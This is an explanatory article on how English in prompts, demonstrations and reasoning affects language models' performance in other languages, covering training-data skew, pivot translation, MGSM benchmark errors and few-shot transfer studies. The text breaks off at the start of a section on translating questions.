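# English as a Bridge Language in Language Models: Few-Shot Transfer to Other Languages and the Bias It Can Bring

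## What is an English bridge, and where can it enter a prompt?

An English bridge is any use of English between a question in another language and its answer. When someone asks a chatbot a question in German and wants a German answer, English can enter through the instructions, a worked example, a translation of the question, or the steps the model writes before answering. If the question, the reasoning and the answer all stay in German, the model is using the native route. People use bridges because today's language models are trained mostly on English text and often give better answers when they work in English.

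### Language models and their training text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous collection of text, repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Whatever the model can do in a language comes directly or indirectly from that text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, describes the trained model as a statistical map of human language that mainly covers languages with plenty of training text.

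English made up 78% of the training text of PaLM, Google's large language model from 2022, according to *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). German was 3.5%, and Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers, was 0.006%. Similarly, all languages other than English together made up 7% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025).

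The web is less English than this. English was the language of 49.7% of websites whose language is known, according to W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026). Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and concedes that its data "has always been biased towards English". Even so, when Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 documents from that archive, only 43% were English. They also estimated the mix of languages in the training data of several models whose makers do not publish it, by having each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages. English made up 92.3% of the output from Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% from Alibaba's Qwen 3, whose output was also 22.8% Chinese.

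Those percentages are less certain than they look. Takase and Honda checked the method against Llama 2, whose language mix Meta did publish, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. A rank correlation compares the order of the languages, so the check supports the ranking better than any particular figure. Still, a gap between 43% and more than 70% is hard to attribute to the method, and it suggests that developers' choices of text add to the web's lean toward English.

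Researchers call languages with a lot of training text, such as English, German and Chinese, high-resource, and those with little, such as Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, low-resource. They have not agreed on a cutoff. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* sets it at 0.1% of PaLM's training text, so Thai (0.04%) counts as low-resource. Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, instead count every language as low-resource except the twenty most frequent in Llama 2 and in PaLM. Neither rule depends on the number of speakers.

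### Demonstrations and cross-lingual transfer

A prompt is the text a user gives a model to continue. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only a question, perhaps with an instruction before it. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. The demonstrations affect which continuation is most likely. For example, after six maths problems, each with a worked solution that ends in a number, the model will most likely continue a seventh problem with another such solution.

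The demonstrations don't change the model's weights. They affect its output only while they are in the prompt, which is why researchers call this in-context learning. Because the method requires no further training, it also needs few examples. On XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in eleven languages, PaLM reached 89.9% with four demonstrations, compared with about 76% for the best earlier system, which was trained on thousands of examples.

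Cross-lingual transfer is when a model uses in one language something it learned, or was shown in the prompt, in another. In few-shot prompting, the demonstrations are in the source language and the question is in the target language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal case, in which arithmetic that a model learned from English text applies just as well in Swahili and only the wording differs, but adds that nothing guarantees this. Some transfer clearly happens, since PaLM solved 46% of a set of school maths problems in Bengali, reasoning in Bengali too, and could hardly have learned to do so from the 0.006% of its training text that was in Bengali. How much carries over presumably depends on cross-lingual alignment, meaning how similarly a model represents the same sentence in two languages.

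### Pivot languages, the older form of the idea

Interpreters used bridge languages long before computers did. When Hernán Cortés dealt with Nahuatl speakers in Mexico, Gerónimo de Aguilar translated his Spanish into Mayan, and Malintzin translated the Mayan into Nahuatl. The language in the middle, here Mayan, is called a bridge or pivot, and using one reduces the number of translation systems needed. Translating directly between every pair of twenty languages other than English, in both directions, takes 20 × 19 = 380 systems. Translating through English takes 40, twenty into English and twenty out of it.

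For machine translation there was a second reason. A translation system learns from parallel texts, the same sentences in two languages, and for most pairs of languages no large collection exists. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Training for Pivot-based Neural Machine Translation*, write the method down for a Spanish sentence $x$, an English sentence $z$ and a French sentence $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid z)$$

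Taken literally, this means considering every possible English sentence, weighting each by how well it translates the Spanish, and adding up the results. There are far too many English sentences for that, so in practice the first system picks the most probable one, and the second translates it without access to the Spanish.

A pivot through English can lose information even when the English translation is correct. Spanish and French each have a familiar and a formal word for "you", but English has only one. The English translation drops the distinction, and the English-to-French system has to pick a form without that information. Mistakes in the first step also carry over. On the test data that Cheng and colleagues used, their English-to-French system scored 31.42 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation, out of 100) when it started from real English sentences, 29.79 when it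 started from English that another system had produced from Spanish, and 23.70 when that English was produced from German.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) lists two limitations of the simple pivot method. Errors compound in the same way, and translation takes twice as long because two systems have to run. Tan, Leng and colleagues (2019) found in *A Study of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* that direct translation works better than pivoting between closely related languages, even with much less direct training data.

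An English bridge in a language model involves the same tradeoff, with slightly different stakes. English comes between a question and its answer rather than between a sentence and its translation, so an error in the English can change the answer itself as well as how it reads.

### The slots of a prompt

Tu and colleagues give the general form of a few-shot prompt. With $\circ$ meaning "followed by", it is

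$$\text{prompt} = I \circ q_1 \circ a_1 \circ q_2 \circ a_2 \circ \dots \circ q_K \circ a_K \circ q_{\text{test}}$$

where $I$ is the instruction, each $q_k$ with its $a_k$ is a demonstration (the question and its solution), and $q_{\text{test}}$ is the question that the user really wants answered. $K$ is the number of demonstrations, often six. The model then adds its reasoning, if any, and its final answer. So there are six places where English can stand: the instruction, the demonstration questions, the demonstration solutions, the test question, the reasoning and the final answer.

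A German problem from *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* is the example for all six. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The question is "Wie viele Tennisbälle hat er jetzt?" ("How many tennis balls does he have now?"), and the answer is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11.

The lightest way to use English as a bridge is to write only the instruction in English. For example, a user might write "Solve this maths problem step by step" and leave the problem itself in German. Tu and colleagues write all their instructions in English, whatever the language of the question, arguing that models do better that way.

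English can enter a demonstration through its question, its solution or both. Suppose Roger's problem is now a demonstration, placed before another German question. The user can write it entirely in German, entirely in English, or with a German question and an English solution. The user can also mix languages across demonstrations, with one each in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. English demonstrations are the natural fallback for someone who has no solved examples in the target language, but they do not combine well with native reasoning, because that user has no example of it to show the model.

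English demonstrations also take up less room in the prompt. Tokenizers split text in poorly represented languages into more tokens, especially when those languages have their own scripts. The demonstrations for PaLM averaged 95 tokens each in English and 199 in Telugu. GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so its prompts could fit six demonstrations in English or German but only one in Telugu, Bengali, Thai or Russian.

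The translate-then-solve route puts the test question into English before the model solves it. The user can run Roger's problem through a separate system (Google Translate, in the 2022 experiments) and give the model only the English, or have the model do the translating, which is called self-translation. *No One Fits All* (2026) contains a self-translation template, a single English prompt used for every language, in which the model writes an English version of the question, then reasons, then answers. A model that gets only the English never sees the German, as in pivot translation, whereas in self-translation the German stays in the prompt and the model can in principle go back to it.

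The model's reasoning can also be in English. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, and an English chain of thought is one in English about a question in another language. Because the model writes these steps, the user can only steer them. In the 2022 experiments, demonstrations that paired German questions with English solutions led the model to write English solutions to new German questions. A model may also write English steps when the prompt contains no English, and that is still an English bridge. Between reading the question and writing the first step, the model does computation that no user sees. The model's latent language is the language that its internal states most resemble partway through this computation. It is separate from the six slots because nobody can write text there.

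The language of the final answer hardly matters in the Roger problem, since 11 is also 11 in German. It matters more for a summary or a letter, because if the model writes one in English, someone has to translate it back, and the text changes language a second time. In their experiments, Mondshine and colleagues translate the model's output into the language of the reference answer before scoring it.

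Six yes-or-no choices make 64 combinations, some of them rather silly. Mondshine and colleagues cut the prompt into four parts instead (instruction, context, examples and output, where the context is the text that the task is about) and try each part in English and in the original language. That makes 16 combinations with demonstrations and 8 without, or 24 for most tasks. The 2022 experiments compared just four routes, and with the tennis balls they look like this:

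| Route | Language of the question | Reasoning | Last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | German | none | "Antwort: 11" |
| Native reasoning | German | "2 Dosen von jeweils 3 Tennisbällen macht 6 Tennisbälle" | "Die Antwort ist 11" |
| English chain of thought | German | "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6 tennis balls" | "The answer is 11" |
| Translate-then-solve | English | the same English steps | "The answer is 11" |

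In the paper, Roger's problem is the first of six demonstrations. The other five are about computers in a server room, chocolates, toys, golf balls and bagels. Each demonstration includes its solution in the format under test. The model is then asked about the eggs that Janet's ducks lay.

### MGSM and what a parallel benchmark can show

The duck problem comes from Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), a benchmark introduced in the same paper. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The researchers took the first 250 test problems from GSM8K, an English collection of school maths problems that need two to eight steps, and had professional translators put them into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were native speakers with at least two years' experience, and they signed a declaration that they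 would not use machine translation. The translation agency sent a random part of the work to a second translator and also compared it with the output of popular translation programs to detect machine translation. The answers are all whole numbers in ordinary digits.

With 250 problems, one problem is worth 0.4 percentage points. That is coarse. A model that would solve half of all such problems in the long run will quite often land three points above or below 50% on a particular 250. Comparing two routes on the same problems is more exact, because only the problems where they disagree count. Tu and colleagues use McNemar's test for this. If the first route alone is right on $b$ problems and the second alone on $c$, the statistic is

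$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would come up by luck less than one time in twenty. Say the routes disagree on 40 problems. A split of 26 to 14 gives 3.0, which falls short, although it is a difference of 4.8 points in the headline scores. A split of 27 to 13 gives 4.2 and passes. For MGSM, then, differences of two or three points between routes deserve little weight unless they recur across languages or models.

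MGSM is a parallel benchmark, meaning that every language has the same items, in this case translated from English. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in French, the arithmetic can't be the cause, because it is the same in both. The cause may be the French wording or the program that marks the answers, both of which have turned out to matter a good deal.

Peter and colleagues, at Google, checked the MGSM problems after noticing that strong models did unexpectedly poorly in French. They found errors that the human translators had missed. One German problem omitted the "not" from a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts. In another, the English text prices every second glass at 60% of the full $5 price, but the German gives the discount to every glass after the first, so four glasses cost $16 in the English version and $14 in the German. The English originals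 also had faults, and the team reworded 22 of the 250.

The marking was worse, because a widely used script read numbers in the English style and counted a French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Reading the answers properly, with no change to the questions, raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali, largely because it wrote its answers in Bengali digits, and the same repair raised its score to 86.4%. Fixing both the marking and the questions narrowed GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2.

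In the last step, the team looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong, and retranslated or reworded them until the models could solve them. This will push strong models towards 100% in every language, whether or not translation was the only problem, so the corrected scores are weak evidence that the best models have no gap left. The gains from better marking don't have this problem. Some smaller models also still had gaps after the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 99.6% of the corrected problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

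Human translators produced MGSM's translations, but many parallel benchmarks are machine-translated. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined machine translations of five English benchmarks into 20 European Union languages. In a French item on moral judgment, "Wrong" was translated as "Faux", which means factually false. A Danish science question asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, after the researchers controlled for whether the model could solve the English original and for errors in the English itself. Language models marked the errors, and the best of them agreed only moderately with professional translators, but the estimate stayed in that range whichever model was used. Correcting for the errors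 statistically raised the scores but mostly preserved the ranking of the systems. Parallel benchmarks are therefore fairly safe for comparing models within one language, but riskier for comparing results across languages.

A study of bridges also has to compare two routes for the same model and the same question. The bridge effect is the change in the answer when the model takes the English route instead of the native one. Faulty items do less harm here, since both routes start from the same faulty German. But the German was translated from English, so turning it back into English probably recovers something close to the original, and more easily than for a sentence first written in German. The model may even have seen the original in training, a possibility that Peter and colleagues raise for MGSM. Parallel benchmarks therefore probably make the English route look somewhat better than it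 is.

MGSM is also nearly too easy to test the strongest models, and researchers have built harder parallel sets, such as *MMATH* (2025), which draws on contest problems and covers ten languages. Harder problems do not fix the remaining limitation, which Takase and Honda point out: parallel benchmarks usually begin in English. MMLU, an often-translated test of general knowledge, has questions on US history and US law. These are translated into Bengali unchanged, and no questions are translated from Bengali into English. Parallel tests seldom include culture-bound questions, whose answers depend on local knowledge, customs or language, and sometimes they cannot. For example, XL-WiC, which Tu and colleagues use beside MGSM, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its items have to differ from language to language because translation does not preserve a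 word's senses.

Culture-bound questions also show the difference between a bridge effect and a base skew, which is hard to see in maths problems. Suppose a user asks a model in Japanese what people have for breakfast. If it answers rice and miso soup on the native route but eggs and toast after reasoning in English, that is a bridge effect. If it answers eggs and toast on both routes, the fault is a base skew, a lean towards English-speaking content that the model shows whatever route it takes. Comparing the two routes will not reveal a base skew, because both answers contain it, so a researcher also needs to know what people in Japan eat.

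## How well do English examples teach a task posed in another language?

English examples usually improve a model's answers to a task posed in another language, but examples in that language usually improve them more. Examples in a mix of languages tend to fall in between. The loss from using English varies a lot: for one large model solving maths problems, it was 8 points in German and 32 in Thai.

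### The first results

Winata, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners*, gave models from the GPT and T5 families a few English examples of a classification task and had them classify text in other languages. The models did significantly better than random guessing and were competitive with the best existing systems for transferring a task from one language to another.

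*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) tested XGLM, a model trained on 30 languages, on XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With 32 examples in a language other than the one being tested, XGLM usually did significantly better than with no examples, though not as well as with examples in the target language. But the gain generally vanished when the researchers used a better-worded prompt, such as an English one. The foreign examples probably helped by making the task clear, which a good English prompt does without them.

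### PaLM and the maths problems

*Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* contains a closer comparison, on the largest version of PaLM and the problems of MGSM. Each prompt held six demonstrations with English solutions, so PaLM always reasoned in English. The demonstration questions were all in the target language, all in English, or mixed, with one each in English and five other high-resource languages. PaLM solved these percentages of the problems:

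| Language of the test question | Target-language examples | Mixed examples | English examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.6 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| French | 51.2 | 43.2 | 37.2 |
| Spanish | 58.0 | 53.2 | 50.4 |
| Russian | 55.6 | 48.0 | 23.6 |
| Chinese | 46.0 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Japanese | 49.6 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Thai | 49.6 | 46.8 | 17.2 |
| Telugu | 46.8 | 46.4 | 30.0 |
| Bengali | 46.4 | 48.4 | 34.4 |
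| Swahili | 44.4 | 43.6 | 24.8 |
| Average of the ten | 50.1 | 47.8 | 32.0 |

The published averages are 51.3%, 48.7% and 34.7%. They include English test questions, for which English examples are already in the target language, so the loss in accuracy from using English examples for other languages is slightly larger than these averages show. Even so, English examples with worked solutions led to far better results than target-language examples without them, which gave PaLM an average of 18.3% over the same ten languages.

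With English examples, scores fell least in German and Spanish and most in Thai and Russian. But closeness to English doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Bengali lost less (12 points) than French (14).

The mixed prompt worked nearly as well as target-language examples even in the five languages it does not contain. In Japanese, Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili, PaLM averaged 45.8% with mixed examples, 47.4% with target-language ones and 26.6% with English ones. The mixed prompt contains five examples that pair a question in another language with a solution in English, and the English prompt contains none. Seeing that pattern probably accounts for most of the gain over English examples, since the mixed prompt cannot have taught PaLM any of these five languages.

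### Mixed examples on eight models

In 2025, Tu and colleagues ran a broader test with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They used MGSM, XL-WiC and the cause-and-effect test XCOPA. For each test question, they drew six examples at random and used the same six in every language. MGSM and XCOPA have the same items in every language, so on those two tests only the language changed. For the mixed-language prompts, they drew each example's language at random from a list of high-resource languages. The solutions in the MGSM examples were always in English.

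Across eight models and three tasks, mixed examples gave higher average accuracy on low-resource languages than English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons, and target-language examples beat mixed ones in 22. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MGSM was 57.1% with English examples, 66.0% with mixed ones and 68.5% with target-language ones. On XL-WiC, the same model scored 44.4%, 57.1% and 62.9%, respectively.

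XL-WiC is a yes-or-no test, so guessing should get about half the questions right. Llama 3.1 got 29.7% right in Persian with English examples and 58.0% with mixed examples. A score so far below guessing means that the model either leaned heavily towards the wrong answer or gave many replies that the marking program could not count. The researchers wrote the fixed wording of each example in that example's language, so after six English examples the Persian question presumably came in wording the model had not seen in the examples. Some of the gain from mixed examples therefore probably came from the model replying in the expected form more often. This is less of a concern for MGSM, where the marking program takes the last number in the reply. Mixed examples raised MGSM scores by 3.8 to 8.9 points on the three models that Tu and colleagues report in most detail.

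The researchers also tried examples in a single high-resource language other than English. Chinese did best of these, beating English in 17 of 21 comparisons, and Japanese often beat English too. Examples in a mix of languages beat Chinese ones in 14 of 21 comparisons. They suggest that a mixture behaves like an average of its languages, which makes it a sensible choice when the best single language is unknown.

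Another experiment kept the English examples but put an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before each one. Compared with unrelated English sentences, sentences in French, Japanese or Chinese raised accuracy in 44 of 54 comparisons, 20 of them significantly. Using several languages at once raised accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, nine of them significantly.

Adding irrelevant foreign-language sentences produced no significant gain in the 18 single-language comparisons on MGSM, a maths reasoning test, and one significant loss (Llama 3.1 with French sentences, from 55.9% to 52.1%). All the significant gains were on the two short-answer tasks, and some of the largest were at scores below chance. On XCOPA, which offers two choices, Japanese sentences raised Aya Expanse from 23.2% to 33.1%. The irrelevant sentences probably changed the form of the models' replies more than their understanding of the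 questions. To improve maths scores, the examples themselves have to be in other languages.

### Is English a poor source language?

Apart from the target language itself, all the source languages in those tests were high-resource. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested every source language with every target language, using 18 languages, four demonstrations per prompt, and six models of at most 4 billion weights. The seven tasks were MGSM, XCOPA, XNLI, paraphrase detection, story endings, news topics and general knowledge.

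They found that the target language was its own best source in only about 24% of cases, and that English was the worst source in about 16%. By chance, each figure would be about 8.6%. The tasks cover 7, 9, 17, 12, 11, 18 and 7 of the languages, which makes 81 pairs of a task and a target language. If the best source in a task with $n$ languages were picked at random, each target would be its own best source with probability $1/n$. That averages one case per task, or 7 of the 81 pairs, and the figure for English coming last is practically the same. So the target language was its own best source nearly three times as often as chance would predict, and English was the worst source nearly twice as often.

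A share of 24% is also compatible with a large advantage for the target language. If it beat any one rival 90% of the time, and those contests were independent, it would beat all eleven other languages on XNLI only $0.9^{11}$, or 31%, of the time. The real share would be higher, because the target language's own score enters every contest and so they are not independent. Still, coming first among many is much harder than beating a single alternative, and with tasks of a few hundred questions luck will often decide the winner.

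#### The donor-recipient correlation

Philippy and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion as well, that languages in which models do well make poor sources, and the reverse. They give each language $\ell$ a donor score and a recipient score. If $S(s,t)$ is the score with examples in language $s$ and questions in language $t$, and there are $n$ languages, these are

$$D(\ell) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t \neq \ell} S(\ell,t), \qquad R(\ell) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq \ell} S(s,\ell)$$

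The correlation between a language's strength as a donor and its strength as a recipient was −0.932. English, Spanish, German and Italian were strong recipients and weak donors, while Thai, Telugu and Bengali were strong donors and weak recipients.

The trouble is that this method gives a strong negative correlation even when the source language makes no difference. Take four languages and suppose that a model scores 80 on English questions, 70 on German, 50 on Thai and 40 on Swahili, whatever language the examples are in:

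| Language | Recipient score | Donor score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | (70 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 53.3 |
| German | 70 | (80 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 56.7 |
| Thai | 50 | (80 + 70 + 40) / 3 = 63.3 |
| Swahili | 40 | (80 + 70 + 50) / 3 = 66.7 |

English looks like the worst donor and Swahili the best, with a correlation of exactly −1, because each language is left out of its own donor average. English's average omits the easy English questions, and Swahili's omits the hard Swahili ones. In general, if sources don't differ, a language's donor average is $D(\ell) = (T - R(\ell))/(n-1)$, where $R(\ell)$ is its recipient score, $T$ is the sum of all recipient scores and $n$ is the number of languages. This is a downward-sloping line. Small real differences between sources would scatter the points around it and give a correlation near −1, such as −0.93.

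Philippy and colleagues took the averaging method from earlier work and describe no correction for this. A simple correction would be to subtract from each score the average for its target language, so that each source is compared only with other sources on the same questions. In the example above, every entry would become zero and the pattern would disappear.

The same problem may affect their comparison of groups of languages. Low-resource sources beat high-resource ones by 0.12 standard deviations, and sources with non-Latin scripts beat Latin-script ones by 0.11. The statistical test has no term for the target language, and the researchers don't specify whether they left out pairs where source and target are the same. If they did, a gap of one standard deviation between high-resource and low-resource targets would produce a difference of about 0.08 between sources with these seven tasks,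 so much of the effect could come from this exclusion. There may be little need for their proposed explanation, that English examples set off too many habits from training while unusual languages force a model to attend to the pattern of the task.

The 24% and 16% figures do compare source languages on the same target language, so they are still valid. Together with Tu and colleagues' results for Chinese and Japanese examples, they are decent evidence that English is a somewhat worse source than we would expect from its share of the training text.

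#### Alignment and replies in the wrong language

Philippy and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which pairs of languages work well. Linguistic similarity, which they measured by grammar, ancestry and sound, mostly did not. Cross-lingual alignment did better. To measure it, they ran the same sentences in different languages through each model, averaged the internal states of the last layer over each sentence, and compared two languages by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold one row per sentence for the two languages, with every column shifted to average zero. The usual linear form is then

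$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the model arranges the sentences in the same way in both languages, apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 when the arrangements are unrelated.

These correlations use the score for each pair of languages, which depends heavily on how proficient the model is in the target language. A language the model is proficient in is presumably both an easy target and well aligned with the others, so alignment would correlate with the score even if the source language made no difference. Conversely, the much larger differences between targets could hide a real benefit from related languages. The result is a reason to test whether alignment can guide the choice of source language,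 but it does not yet show that it can.

Most of these tasks need only a label or a number, but when the answer is longer, the model may also reply in the wrong language. Philippy and colleagues tested this in 15 languages with four demonstrations, counting a reply as a pass only if every line was in the requested language. Demonstrations in Latin script led to more wrong-language replies than demonstrations in other scripts, and these replies were more common when the requested language used a non-Latin script. They also report a correlation of 0.63 between how often a language leads to wrong-language replies when used for the demonstrations and how often it gets them when requested. That is hard to reconcile with the script results, which point to the opposite relationship. Neither linguistic similarity nor alignment predicted the confusion, with every correlation below 0.3. Someone who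 wants summaries in Thai should therefore check the language of the replies as well as their quality.

#### Reconciling the two studies

The 2025 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Tu and colleagues compared target-language examples with one alternative at a time, whereas Philippy and colleagues counted how often target-language examples ranked first among 7 to 18 options. The remaining differences probably come from the models and prompts.

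- **Model size.** The 2026 models have at most 4 billion weights, while the open models in the 2025 study have 7 to 12 billion.
- **Reasoning.** The 2025 MGSM examples include worked English solutions. The 2026 prompt forbids any calculation and asks only for the final number. Even PaLM solved under a fifth of the problems that way, so small models probably solve few, and the ranking of sources then owes a lot to luck.
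- **Wording.** The 2026 study uses English instructions and English answer labels throughout, so the examples show the expected form of the answer whatever their language. In the 2025 study the wording followed the language of the examples, which gave target-language examples an extra advantage.

The 2025 results are more relevant to using a mid-sized model for a task that needs reasoning. Neither study includes any of the strongest current models, for which the language of the examples may matter much less.

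### What to do without target-language examples

#### Translating the examples

A simple remedy is to machine-translate the English examples, as Tu and colleagues did with Google's translation system. For low-resource languages, they report results on MGSM and XCOPA for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral NeMo 12B. In all six comparisons, the translated examples beat examples in a mix of high-resource languages and came within 2.5 points of genuine target-language examples. On MGSM, Llama 3.1 solved 68.6% of problems with translated examples and 68.5% with genuine ones. This method needs a usable translation system for the target language, but only a handful of examples have to be translated, and only once. Translating every test question into English is a different method with different risks.

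When the examples contain long passages, translating them in full costs more and leaves more room for errors. In *Cross-lingual QA*, Kim, Ki and colleagues (2024) left the passage of each example in English and translated only the question and answer. They tested two multilingual models, XGLM and BLOOM, each with about 7 billion weights, using five examples per prompt. On XQuAD, a reading test, XGLM scored 35.2 with English examples, 38.1 with fully translated ones and 41.7 with partly translated ones. In a separate run, it scored 40.1 when only the question was translated and 41.5 when both question and answer were.

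Their method beat full translation in seven of eight comparisons, but this result is less impressive than it looks. Four of the eight are on XNLI and XCOPA, where the models scored below chance (about 33% and 50%). The XQuAD examples were machine-translated, so errors in the long passages may have lowered the fully translated version's scores. On MLQA, a reading test with human-made examples, the method gained 1.5 points for XGLM and lost 1.0 for BLOOM. It is safer to conclude that leaving the passages in English does little harm.

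#### Choosing the English examples by meaning

Another approach is to choose English examples that resemble the question. In *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung (2024) retrieved the three closest English examples for each question using a sentence encoder, a program that turns sentences in many languages into comparable lists of numbers. They tested XGLM and BLOOM on 25 low-resource languages and seven better-resourced ones, and concluded that the retrieved English examples did about as well as three similar examples in the target language.

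Their detailed results give a less cheerful picture. The scores are weighted F1, a measure out of 100 that balances wrong inclusions against omissions. These are the averages for XGLM:

| Test | No examples | Retrieved English examples | Retrieved target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, ten Indigenous languages of the Americas | 17.3 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Sentiment, six regional languages of Indonesia | 61.0 | 61.7 | 61.9 |
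| News topics, nine languages of Africa | 39.7 | 56.8 | 64.5 |

Random guessing would score about 33 on the inference test, which has three possible answers, so neither kind of example taught the model that task. Neither kind helped much in the Indonesian languages. Examples clearly helped only on the African news topics, where the target-language ones scored nearly 8 points higher. Choosing English examples by meaning rather than at random raised the score in Amharic from 24 to 55 but made no difference over the other eight African languages (57.0 against 57.1). It did help in the better-resourced languages, where retrieved English examples scored 45.8 on the sentiment of tweets, random English ones 38.0 and retrieved target-language ones 46.5. The encoder that chooses the examples probably handles the low-resource languages poorly, so its choices there would be little better than random.

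Cahyawijaya and colleagues also tested a method for people who have translated sentences but no solved examples. The method, query alignment, adds to the prompt a few sentences that resemble the question, each with its English translation. It improved the score in 56% of experiments, by about 10%, and reduced it in the rest, by about 5%. Adding a line that translates only the answer labels, such as "positive" and "negative", reduced the score in 88% of experiments, by about 20%, so it is better to leave the labels in English.

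#### Diverse examples that lead into English

Examples in several languages can also prompt a model to translate from another language. Nguyen, Aljunied and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing LLMs for Low-Resource Languages by Leveraging their English Dominant Abilities*, gave a model four sentences, in Arabic, Chinese, Vietnamese and French, each followed by its English translation. After a fifth sentence in Igbo, the most likely continuation is its English translation, though none of the examples is in Igbo. They then reversed the resulting Igbo-English pairs and used them as examples for translating from English into Igbo.

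The translations were scored out of 100 with chrF++, which measures their overlap with a human translation in short runs of characters and words. With the largest BLOOM model, the method scored 28.7 for translation into English from 21 African languages and 47.6 from 13 Indic ones. With eight genuine examples in the language itself, the model scored 28.6 and 47.3. But a specialised translation system scored 48.4 on the African languages, so the prompt helps the model use what it already knows without adding to that knowledge. The idea also worked for answering questions about a passage. With examples in English, Vietnamese and Chinese, GPT-3.5's score in Thai rose from 26.3 to 54.0, about the same as the 53.8 it reached with three genuine examples.

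#### Related languages

There is little good evidence that a close relative of the target language, such as Hindi for Marathi, makes a better bridge than English. When Nguyen and colleagues had BLOOM translate ten Indic languages into English, it scored 43.3 with four Hindi examples, 44.9 with four Vietnamese examples and 45.5 with the varied set. With Hindi examples, the model tended to keep translating as if from Hindi. In the Indonesian sentiment test, Cahyawijaya and colleagues replaced the English prompt and examples with Indonesian ones, and BLOOM did worse in most cases.

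In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by translating from English into Konkani, with Marathi as the bridge, and into Tunisian Arabic, with Modern Standard Arabic as the bridge. Each example gave a sentence in all three languages, and the prompt also included the test sentence already translated into the bridge language. Without examples, the two models, of 7 and 8 billion weights, often drifted into Marathi, Hindi or Modern Standard Arabic, and sometimes scored close to 1 out of 100.

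Examples without the bridge language fixed much of this for Konkani. Adding the Marathi bridge raised one model's chrF++ only from 29.6 to 30.3. It did not raise the other model's chrF++, but it did raise that model's BLEU from 3.7 to 5.7. Adding a bridge brought no consistent gain for Tunisian Arabic. The test sets held only 200 and 100 sentences. The bridge translations also came from an existing collection, so gains should be smaller when the bridge has to be generated too.

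#### Code as a common medium

Code looks much the same whatever language its user speaks. In *When natural language is not enough*, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) replaced the worked solutions in maths demonstrations with short Python-style programs. A Chinese example still has a Chinese question and Chinese comments, but its solution has lines such as `tennis_balls = 5`. With target-language examples, GPT-4 averaged 71.2% on MGSM when the solutions were programs and 68.4% when they were prose. GPT-3.5 averaged 57.5% and 55.9%, and Mistral 7B scored 48.0% with both.

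Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that programs help most in low-resource languages. They report an advantage over prose of about 1.8 points in high-resource languages and a little over 2.1 in low-resource ones. The difference between those two figures is smaller than what a single MGSM problem adds to a score, so the evidence better supports the claim that programs help slightly in both. The programs are also not entirely language-neutral, since their variable names and Python's keywords are English.

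## When does translating the question or reasoning in English raise accuracy?

Translating a question into English, or reasoning about it in English, raises accuracy when the model handles the original language much worse than English and the translation keeps the question's meaning. For models from 2022 and 2023, this was true of almost every language. Newer models still gain a lot in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but they gain little in languages such as Spanish and Chinese, where some do better without English.

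### Three routes through school maths

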